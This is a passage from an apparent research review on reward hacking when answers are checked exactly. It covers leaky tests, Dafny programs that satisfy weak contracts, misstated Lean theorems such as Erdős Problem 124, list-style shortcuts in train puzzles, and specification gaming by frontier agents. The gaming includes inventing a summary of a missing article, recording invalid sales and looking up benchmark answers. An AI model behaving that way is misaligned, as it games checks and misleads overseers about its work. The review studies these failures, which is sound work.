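This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and the check made no errors, since the last two digits of every accepted answer were right. It is also close to a worst case, because the researchers planted the hint and taught the model to copy it before reinforcement learning began. Copying is a single habit that works on every prompt, and it is presumably easier than converting the digits. The hacked share also started above one half in both mixtures, so the experiment doesn't test whether a smaller share would have shrunk.

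### Training on leaky tests

Errors that a verifier accepts can behave quite differently when nobody planted them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models on MBPP, a public set of short programming problems with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward and another with only the extra tests. Both groups had the same problems, random seeds, settings and amount of training, and neither had a KL penalty. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with five runs of 400 steps in each group.

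Zhang preregistered the main comparison, setting a threshold of 1.5 percentage points before any results existed. It tested whether models trained on the original tests would fall at least that far behind models trained on the extra tests. Both groups were scored with the extra tests on 292 problems they had not trained on. The models trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points, so the gap was below the threshold. Both groups improved on the untrained model.

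The errors didn't become noticeably more common during training. Among programs that passed the original tests, 14.5 per cent failed the extra ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference too small to show a trend. Some extra tests reject acceptable code, so not all of these programs were wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of them and classed about 48 per cent as wrong. The interval is wide, from 36 to 61 per cent, because the errors cluster on a few problems.

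The leak still distorted the measured reward. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than those trained on the extra tests, without a matching advantage on new problems. Zhang could also predict which problems would leak. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the model and measured how many of the answers that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the same share during training. On problems flagged as leaky, 45.9 per cent of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the rest.

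Zhang thinks training selected errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. On 9 of 11 problems with persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors in untrained models as in trained ones. On the problem with the most such errors, all 55 programs classed as genuinely wrong differed from one another. When errors are this varied, training has no single output to strengthen.

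The result is consistent with the gradient-flow analysis, which gives a condition under which correctness falls but does not claim that every leaky verifier meets it. If the hacked share of accepted programs stays flat while the pass rate rises, correct programs become more common, as they do at the penalised optimum. But the result counts against treating the softmax threshold as a forecast. A policy that followed the threshold would shift towards errors on problems where errors made up most of the accepted programs and away from them on other problems, whereas Zhang found that the pattern hardly changed from problem to problem.

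Training may also have been too short or too gentle to show much change. The main model improved by less than 3 points on new problems, which left it far from the near-total pass rates at which the theoretical example goes wrong. Zhang did 12 new runs of 800 steps on two other small models, again with preregistered criteria, and found no growth in either. The test could have detected a fairly slow rise in one model, but in the other it would probably have missed a rise of about 4 points over the whole run. The experiment did not cover larger models or longer programs.

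One comparison hints at damage. On new problems identified as leaky from the untrained model's answers, the main model scored 1.6 points lower after training on the original tests than after training on the extra ones. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, five problems accounted for most of the difference, and the difference was reversed in one of the other models.

The copied hint and the leaky tests fit a pattern that Gupta and Joshi find across their review, where the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. In one controlled study they describe, researchers made a verifier of arithmetic answers accept any response containing a chosen trigger. When the trigger was "python", the policy solved 0.6 per cent of problems after training, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean verifier. When the trigger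 was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage tracked how much a trigger raised the chance of reward, multiplied by how often the policy used it before training.

Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory for such exploitable errors. The gradient-flow conditions fill part of that gap, but only for an idealised learner. To predict the outcome of a real run, a developer would also need the gradients of the three groups, and they can't compute those for correct outputs and accepted errors without first being able to tell the two apart.

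## Programs and theorems proved against the wrong statement

A proof, unlike a test suite, covers every input, and software can check it. Proof checkers are therefore the closest thing developers have to an exact grader, and training against one is the strongest test of the claim that an exact grader ends reward hacking.

### What Dafny and Lean check

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes a method and a contract for it. The contract's `requires` clauses (preconditions) state what must be true of the inputs, and its `ensures` clauses (postconditions) state what must then be true of the result. Dafny turns the code and the contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automated solver. If the solver proves them all, the method meets its contract on every input the preconditions allow.

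Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the example of a method that uses a loop to add up the numbers from 1 to n. Its postcondition is that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. Because the loop may run any number of times, the solver needs the programmer to supply an invariant, a condition that holds after every pass. Here the invariant is that the sum after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it gives the postcondition when the loop stops at i = n. Dafny will therefore reject a correct program if its invariant is too weak.

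In the proof language Lean, by contrast, a user or an AI system constructs the whole proof. The kernel then checks that it proves the stated theorem, so nobody has to trust the search that produced the proof, however strange its methods.

Users of both systems still have to trust or check other things. A Dafny user relies on the translation into formulas, the solver, and the compiler that turns the verified program into C#, Java or another ordinary language. A Lean user relies on a much smaller kernel, but still has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the axioms it depends on. Both languages also have ways to bypass verification. A Dafny program can include `assume false`, from which anything follows, or an annotation that switches verification off. Lean has `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof through with a warning. A grader can search for all of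 these.

### Training on Dafny's verdict

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on programming problems from the APPS collection. The tasks came from Vericoding, a benchmark with formal contracts generated automatically from the problems' English descriptions. Tan used 618 problems for training and held back 265. Each prompt contained a description, a contract and an empty method body. Training used GRPO, with eight programs per prompt and no KL penalty.

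A program scored 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Tan also blocked the most obvious ways of tampering with the check. The grader compared the contract in the model's answer with the original, and the answer scored 0 if the model had changed the contract, written `assume false` or switched verification off.

The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the reward on the training problems had risen to 0.752. Tan's abstract reports the rise as an increase in "verified reward" from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. The average includes partial credit for compiling, so the share of programs that Dafny verified may be lower. It would be 53.4 per cent if every program that failed to verify still compiled, and 58.1 per cent if none of them did. By the same reasoning, the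 untrained model may have verified 2.2 per cent of its programs or none.

Tan then read the model's answers to five held-out problems, which the training software had saved at each evaluation. The answers had become short, often a single line, and they hardly changed between evaluations.

### Two verified answers

The first example comes from a problem called Cowbell Packing. Without the conditions on its inputs, the contract and the model's answer look like this:

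```
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The contract requires only a number that is not negative. The program ignores the cowbells and returns zero, so Dafny verified it and the model earned the full reward. This is the same failure as the sorting routine that returns an empty list, except that here a model produced it while training on a verifier's verdict.

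In the second example, the problem asks how much of a farm is left for use, and the contract contains a function that computes the answer:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

The program returns 24 for a 5 by 7 farm, as the formula does, and is also correct for every other size, so it would satisfy someone who wanted a program for this calculation. Tan still counts the answer as specification hacking, because the model was supposed to work out the calculation and instead called a function given in the prompt.

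So the answer meets the user's target but not the trainer's. Tan wanted a model that could write algorithms, and this answer required no algorithm. That goal concerns the policy, so it can't be expressed as a verdict on one program. The same ambiguity exists in Tan's example of adding up the numbers from 1 to n. A method that returns n(n + 1)/2 without a loop meets the contract, and most programmers would prefer it, though a teacher who had set the exercise to practise loops would not.

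Fixing one of these faults can also introduce the other. To rule out "return 0", a contract has to specify the result precisely, and often the easiest way to do that is to write a function that computes it. A contract can avoid both faults when recognising a right answer is simpler than producing one. For example, a contract for sorting can require an ordered list with the same items without showing how to sort. But the farm problem consists of one formula, so a contract that fixes the answer more or less has to contain the solution. Dafny has "ghost" functions, which proofs can use but running code cannot call, but the model could still copy the formula from one.

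Neither example counts as a hack under the formal definition earlier in Tan's thesis, where the hack rate is the share of verified programs that alter the contract or use a forbidden device. The two programs do neither, so they are "strict successes". The definition covers tampering with the specification, but not programs that exploit a weak specification without changing it. Tan acknowledges that such filters cannot fully detect contracts that require too little or reveal too much.

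Five problems show that this happens but are too few to establish how often. Even if the five were a random sample and all five saved answers had exploited a faulty contract, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would extend down to about 48 per cent. Some of the gain was real learning. The untrained model scored almost nothing on the same held-out problems, including those with weak contracts, so training must at least have taught it to write Dafny that compiles. Running the verified programs on ordinary tests for the original problems would help to separate real learning from the exploitation of faulty contracts.

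### Fewer tasks and lower rewards

Tan responded by changing the tasks. The new pool was the whole Dafny part of the benchmark, 2,334 tasks from eight sources, including APPS. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated each task from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the English description, and on how much the contract gave away. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that were not trivial and whose contracts were reasonably faithful and gave away little.

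The filter kept the smallest share of tasks from APPS, the source of the first run's problems. It kept 196 of 677 APPS tasks (29 per cent), compared with 66 per cent of the tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of existing Dafny programs. The APPS tasks it removed may not all have had faulty contracts, because the filter also removed tasks for being too easy and relied on a language model's ratings.

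On the filtered tasks, the average held-out reward started at 0.003, rose to 0.247 by step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The reward on the training tasks fell over the same period, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan concludes that the reward had become more accurate but harder to learn from.

The lower scores are consistent with the first run's scores having come partly from faulty contracts, but the tasks and the answer format had also changed. The new task set drew on more sources and excluded the easiest tasks. The model also had to answer in JSON, a structured text format, and an answer with broken formatting could earn nothing however good the program was. In a later run with a larger model, about 70 per cent of the first answers failed because of formatting alone.

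Faulty contracts might have a large influence on a weak model because of how GRPO works. It compares the eight answers to a prompt with each other, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight earn the same reward. If the reward is pass or fail, a task that the model passes once in 100 attempts produces a mixed group about 8 per cent of the time, while a task that it passes half the time does so about 99 per cent of the time. Early training therefore draws mostly on tasks that are easy to pass, including those whose contracts require too little. Removing these contracts takes away misleading lessons, but it also takes away many of the groups from which the model could learn.

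Tan also reports in the abstract that training with several attempts per task raised the pass rate on the filtered tasks from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. These figures come from different systems and measure different things. The 9.7 per cent is the final average reward of the 7-billion-parameter model, which had one attempt per task and could earn partial credit. The 31.1 per cent is the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model with about 30 billion parameters, solved within four attempts, with Dafny's error messages provided after each failure. Training raised the larger model's share from 5.4 to 31.1 per cent. Tan warns against reading the comparison between the two systems as a test of repeated attempts. The saved records support this warning, since 87 of 90 successes on held-out tasks came at the first attempt.

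### When the model writes the contract

In Tan's experiment, the model wrote a program for a fixed contract. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse task, in which the model writes a contract for a fixed program. Dafny's verdict is even less informative here, because it establishes only that the program satisfies the contract, and the easiest contract to satisfy is one that demands nothing. Every program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`. Every program also satisfies a contract with the precondition `requires false`, because no input meets that precondition and so the contract never applies.

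Less extreme versions are harder to notice. One method in the dataset searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The dataset's own contract requires only that a matching item exist if the method returns true, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it.

Huang and colleagues explain how training could push a model towards empty contracts. Their reward gives 0.05 for an answer in a usable format, another 0.15 if it compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. An empty contract would get 0.50 from these parts, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would get only 0.20. A model that can't yet write good contracts might then learn to write empty ones. To prevent this, they set the whole reward to zero for contracts such as `ensures true` and reserve the remaining 0.50 for contracts that reject wrong outputs.

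They present the drift as a risk but do not measure it directly, and their results give it only limited support. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the part of the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. Its contracts still became slightly more demanding, rejecting 19.1 per cent of the wrong outputs on average, compared with 17.8 per cent before reinforcement learning and 22.2 per cent with the full reward. The penalty for empty contracts presumably still applied in that run, so it doesn't show the effect of Dafny's verdict alone.

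A different reward came closer to producing the drift. It gave a contract the last 0.50 if Dafny could prove that the contract implied the dataset's own. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training with this reward raised the rate of successful verification by a relative 44 per cent, while the share of wrong outputs that the contracts rejected fell from 18.2 to 17.6 per cent. That drop is small and could be chance, but one example shows why such a reward would stop helping. For the method that searches a list, the model added a clause about the first item only. The new contract was stronger than the dataset's, so it earned full marks, but it still allowed the method to miss a match anywhere else in the list.

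Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding the model only for contracts that rejected wrong outputs, not for verification. The resulting contracts rejected 29.4 per cent of the wrong outputs, the highest rate of all, but Dafny could verify fewer of these contracts than before reinforcement learning. When trained on only one of the two rewards, the model could neglect what the other measured.

Larger programs can expose some weak contracts. When one method calls another, Dafny relies on the called method's contract and ignores its code. If the contract for a method that finds the maximum of a list guarantees only a number at least as large as every item, Dafny cannot prove in the caller that the number is in the list, and verification may fail there. Huang and colleagues think this is why their more accurate contracts also made whole programs easier to verify. But the outermost method, whose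 contract the user depends on, has no caller within the program, so its contract isn't checked this way.

Scoring a contract only on which outputs it accepts can miss some mistakes in its precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a contract by hand whose postcondition accepted every correct output in a test set and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs that the program needed to handle. A proof against that contract would be valid but would guarantee nothing about those inputs. The example doesn't show that models often write such preconditions.

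Checking that a specification is well formed does little to show that it is correct. Nair and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol use four procedures to write Lean specifications for the 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of verified programs. Lean accepted between 85 and 96 per cent of them as well formed, but this check rules out errors of grammar and type but not of meaning. Tan cites an earlier result on the same benchmark, in which OpenAI's o3 wrote correct specifications for 52.3 per cent of the tasks.

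Lahiri reports that the automated checks which exposed the empty-list gap in a "strong" specification also found five mistakes that human reviewers had missed. Three specifications had the wrong label, and two were inconsistent because of copying errors.

### Theorems that say something else

In mathematics, the formal statement of a theorem plays the role of the contract, and small slips can change its meaning. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Division by zero also gives 0, because Lean's library assigns every division a value. These conventions are harmless to someone who knows them, but a translator who writes an ordinary minus sign or fraction without excluding such cases may state a theorem that is true or false only because of how Lean handles them. A theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other is trivial to prove, just as any program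 meets a contract with `requires false`.

A correct formal statement can be weaker than its name suggests. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that among n points in the plane, at most about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs lie at distance exactly 1, for some constant C. A Lean proof might show that for every C, some large set of points exceeds this bound, or that for some fixed δ above zero, arbitrarily large sets have more than n^(1 + δ) such pairs. The second result is strictly stronger, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Someone could announce either one as a disproof of the conjecture, so a reader would have to check the formal statement to know which was proved.

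In more advanced subjects, even writing the statement is a research task. Tan mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which mathematicians formalised a theorem of Peter Scholze's. A team of experts spent a month translating only the statement of the project's key intermediate theorem. Some famous problems could not be stated using only the definitions in Lean's mathematical library. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture says that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that the library defined neither of them.

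Translating problems into formal statements automatically takes less work but is less reliable. Tan describes work by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, who found that an accurate translator followed by a strong prover can do much worse than either does alone, because the formal statement does not always match the problem as worded. Benchmarks need maintenance for similar reasons. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, published a revised version of MiniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems in formal languages, along with a reported score of 90 per cent. Scores on the original and revised versions are not directly comparable if the statements differ.

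A wrong statement may do less harm in training a prover than a weak contract did in Tan's experiment. If the trainer wants a system that can prove formal statements, a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still useful practice. (A training set full of contradictory hypotheses would be different, since it would reward a habit of looking for contradictions.) The harm comes later, when someone uses the prover to settle a question and takes a checked proof of the wrong statement as the answer.

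One such case is Problem 480 in a collection of questions by Paul Erdős. According to Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, but the proof made no progress on the problem Erdős had posed.

### Erdős Problem 124

The best-known case is less clear-cut. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems. Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician then working with Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, gave it Problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean.

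The problem starts with a choice of whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 will do, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The easier version is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power of each number at most once. In this version 1 counts as a power of every d, so with 3, 4 and 7 the available terms are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on.

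A known result, Brown's criterion, settles it. If an increasing list starts with 1, and each later term is at most one more than the sum of all the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. In the example, the terms before 9 add up to 17, so 9 is well below the limit of 18.

The general proof is short. Let b be the next term in the list. For each chosen number d, let D be the first power of d that has not yet appeared, so D is at least b. The powers of d that have appeared add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (b − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so the sum of all the terms before b is at least b − 1. So b is at most one more than that sum, as the criterion requires. This proves more than the question asked, because it covers every positive whole number and not only the large ones.

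The harder version leaves out the small powers and requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. Without 1 in the list, the argument fails at the first step. For 3, 4 and 7, the remaining powers are 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, and no sum of them gives 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The question is whether such gaps eventually stop for every suitable choice of numbers, however many small powers are left out.

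Bloom explained the difference between the two versions in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion that Anh Nguyễn started on a forum for Lean users. Erdős had posed both. The harder one appeared in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and the easier one in two problem collections that Erdős published alone in 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one, and its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Bloom considered the solved version about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously worked on it. He had not tried it himself before adding it to the website.

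In this case, the Lean statement matched the English one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Alexeev as believing that the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on the website. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. The kernel checked the proof correctly, and the English statement matched something Erdős had written, but it may not be the problem he intended.

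Nobody can be sure which version Erdős meant. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and miswritten it in 1997. But he also noted that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant the easier question seriously. Aristotle's proof succeeds if the goal was to answer a question that Erdős asked, but not if it was to answer the question in the original paper. Improving Lean would not settle which goal is the right one.

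Buzzard had anticipated the difficulty on the same forum. He wrote that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right, and someone should check whether the literature already contained a solution. He added that an existing formal version of the question from Google DeepMind seemed to have a problem.

Mathematicians who use these tools have adopted some of this caution. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* quotes an account of work on Problem 367, in which Alexeev had Aristotle complete the Lean proof but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". In cod1r's online discussion *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, a commenter who claimed to work at Harmonic wrote that a Lean proof leaves no doubt, "assuming you have formalized the statement correctly".

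Problem 728 shows that the reservation is sometimes met. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle and produced a proof in Lean. Sothanaphan translated the proof into ordinary mathematics so that more people could read it.

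Flawed statements can make up a large share of a prover's successes even when they are rare. Suppose a prover attempts 500 open problems, and 25 of the formal statements are flawed in ways that make them much easier than the original problems. If it proves 20 of those 25 and 5 of the 475 sound statements, then 80 per cent of its proofs are of flawed statements, although only 5 per cent of the statements are flawed. A stronger prover that proved the same 20 flawed statements and 80 sound ones would lower that share to 20 per cent. An unexpectedly easy proof of an old problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement, particularly if the prover rarely succeeds on problems of that kind.

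Careful selection of problems can reduce this risk. For the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom took 68 of the 652 problems on the website that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the 68 for their mathematical interest and difficulty. A system succeeds if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, with a budget of $300 per problem, scored 3 per cent, or about two problems. Allowing disproofs makes the exact wording matter even more, because a system would get credit for disproving a conjecture that is false only in a case its translator forgot to exclude. With so few successes, one misstated conjecture could account for half of the score.

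## Exact checks of the answer that leave the reasoning unchecked

Tan's farm program returned the right area for every farm, but Tan wanted a model that could work out the calculation for itself. The same problem can arise whenever a designer treats answers as evidence of something else, such as an ability to find general rules, a sound derivation or the real reasons for a decision. A check can then be right about every answer and still reward a policy that lacks what the designer wanted.

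The US standards agency NIST describes two examples of cheating in AI evaluations. Some agents working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, searched the project's version history and found information about later versions of the code. A repair copied from a later version may be correct, but it is not evidence that the agent can fix bugs. In the second example, Scale AI found some models looking up benchmark answers online. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered performance by about 15 per cent. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule, because the score may then not measure what the evaluator thinks it does.

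### A rule for the trains or a list of them

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studies this problem with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The prompt asks for a minimal logical rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, and that captures the underlying pattern in their attributes. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train 1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is:

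```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. But a model can also answer with a list:

```
eastbound(train0).
westbound(train1).
```

The verifier runs the answer as a small program and checks that it labels every train in the puzzle correctly. It can't just compare the answer with a stored rule, because the same rule can be written in many ways. The rule and the list both label the two trains correctly, so the verifier accepts both without error. They differ only on a new train, which the rule can classify but the list can't.

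Models listed the eastbound trains in two ways. GPT-5 Mini sometimes named them one after another. GPT-5 once wrote a statement of the form "T is eastbound if it has car 0_1, or …, or car 10_1". This is worded as a rule but is also a list, because it identifies trains by the names of their cars. The paper suggests that optimisation may have pushed the model to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a rule and the model kept to that format. We can't tell from the outputs alone which explanation is right.

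### Renaming the trains

To detect lists, the researchers ran each answer again on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. For example, train0 might become t1 and car0 might become c1, while colours and other attributes stay the same. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because no train is named train0. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

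Each model made one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles, which spanned 20 levels of difficulty. The models trained without RLVR, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 Mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones.

More reasoning also helped GPT-5 Mini find real rules. On the hardest quarter of the puzzles, it solved 8 per cent with a valid rule at low effort, 23 per cent at medium and 44 per cent at high. But shortcuts grew faster, from none of its accepted answers on those puzzles at low effort to about 24 per cent at medium and about 35 per cent at high.

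One small model, GPT-5 Nano, produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. The link with difficulty holds without it, since the other models together produced about 4 shortcuts in the easier half and 128 in the harder half. The link with RLVR is less clear. Two Olmo-3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts, while a successor with more of the same training produced 13. The researchers also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Only about half of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, so those models had fewer chances to produce a shortcut that passed.

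A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, with the same settings except for the verifier. The reward was based on the original puzzles in the first run and on the renamed ones in the second. In the first run, scores on both versions rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero.

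So the weaker check was enough to produce shortcuts in this set-up, although each verifier had only one run. The first model's score on the renamed puzzles stopped rising but did not collapse, which suggests that it mostly stopped improving at finding rules rather than losing the ability.

The renaming check doesn't match the target exactly either. A model could describe each eastbound train by its attributes and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions, the answer would pass the check, even though it would be as specific to the puzzle as a list of names. The researchers also used only one benchmark and leave open whether their findings extend to other kinds of reasoning.

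### What a test suite specifies

Listing the trains is much like writing a program that stores the expected output for each test. Suppose a test suite has inputs x₁, …, xₙ and expected outputs t₁, …, tₙ. It accepts a program f if and only if

f(xᵢ) = tᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

The suite checks this condition exactly, but the condition concerns only the tested inputs. If a function takes one of 256 possible inputs and returns yes or no, 100 tests leave its output on the other 156 inputs unconstrained. About 9 × 10^46 functions pass, and only one of them is correct on all 256 inputs. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder to store their answers, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong functions that would pass.

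Most of those functions are so bizarre that no model is likely to write them. Zhang's models, which trained on about three tests per problem, did not produce noticeably more errors as training went on. The risk is greater when a model has the tests' expected outputs and can't pass the tests by solving the problem.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues created this situation with the faulty LiveCodeBench tests described earlier, using Claude Sonnet 4 to introduce the errors. A model had three attempts at each problem and saw the expected and actual outputs after each failure, so it could pass by special-casing the faulty input.

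In another of their settings, a model has to summarise three articles and save the summaries in a file, but one article is missing. The grading script, which is in the same folder, requires exactly three entries, each with the right file name and an answer of 200 to 500 characters. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script, then made up a summary of the missing article. The script correctly reported that the model's answer had the right format.

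### Gaming across models and settings

These settings belong to a suite of eight, three of which involve coding. In one of the others, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent can raise its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. The newest models they tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025.

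To examine the effect of training, they compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reasoning training, including RLVR on mathematics and code. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent in relative terms. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

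The smallest increase was in the Olmo pair, whose first model had already learned from the reasoning of other RL-trained models. DeepSeek-R1 gamed 56 per cent more often than DeepSeek-V3.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking answers with a program. Some of the second models were also trained with learned reward models, and the second Olmo model was also trained on preferences. The first models sometimes failed at complicated tasks before they got far enough to game them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and also finds substantially more reward hacking in the model trained by reinforcement learning. Neither study shows how much of the increase came from errors accepted during training and how much from a general style of reasoning.

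Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at different levels of effort gamed more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This instruction nearly eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on the faulty tests. Outside an experiment, a developer often wouldn't know which exploit to forbid.

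Averages over a few settings may also be poor predictors of how a model behaves elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models on 21 text games with planted loopholes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined a low rate of hacking with a high rate of honest wins, but a model's tendency to hack in one setting did not predict how it behaved in another.

### Right answers reached the wrong way

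Benchmarks in mathematics and science usually compare only the final answer with a stored one. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how models reached the answers that earned credit in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. They call it "solution hacking" when a model reaches a right answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut, such as a guess or a numerical search. A method that differs from the reference solution isn't a hack if experts would accept it as using the skill that the problem tests.

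One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model took the sixth root, found that the primes must be near 200,162, and tested odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 until six primes gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the search replaced the number theory they expected. But the method proves the answer, since a whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way. Their objection makes sense only if the goal includes a particular kind of derivation, in addition to the right primes and a conclusive check.

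Guessing is a clearer fault. A model might calculate the first three terms of a sequence, fit a simple formula to them, and use it to give the hundredth term. If the formula happens to be right, the answer will be right, even though three terms were not enough to justify it.

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and research-level problems. They estimate that the share of each model's credited answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7 per cent. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the hacked share rose with difficulty, from 2.2 per cent on easy problems to 28.3 per cent on competition problems and 37.4 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

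These estimates come from a panel of language models that Ren and colleagues compared with expert judgments. The panel missed 39 per cent of the solutions that experts called hacked and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of those they called clean. Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because, in the expert sample, the panel missed more hacks than it wrongly flagged. That may not hold for every model. If both error rates stayed the same, the panel would overestimate hacking wherever the true rate was below about 30 per cent, because there would be more clean solutions to flag by mistake. But the false-alarm rate clearly varies, since the panel flagged only 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems. The individual percentages are therefore rough, although the experts classed 35 per cent of their sample as hacked.

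Ren and colleagues also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline problems they couldn't solve rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, while the share of answers that were both right and free of hacks fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. The models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems. If they could have derived the answers they had previously found by shortcuts, the share of answers that were both right and free of hacks should have risen.

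The study doesn't show that training on final answers caused the shortcuts. Successive versions of GPT and Gemini became more accurate and hacked less, as did Claude Opus until version 4.8, which hacked more than 4.7.

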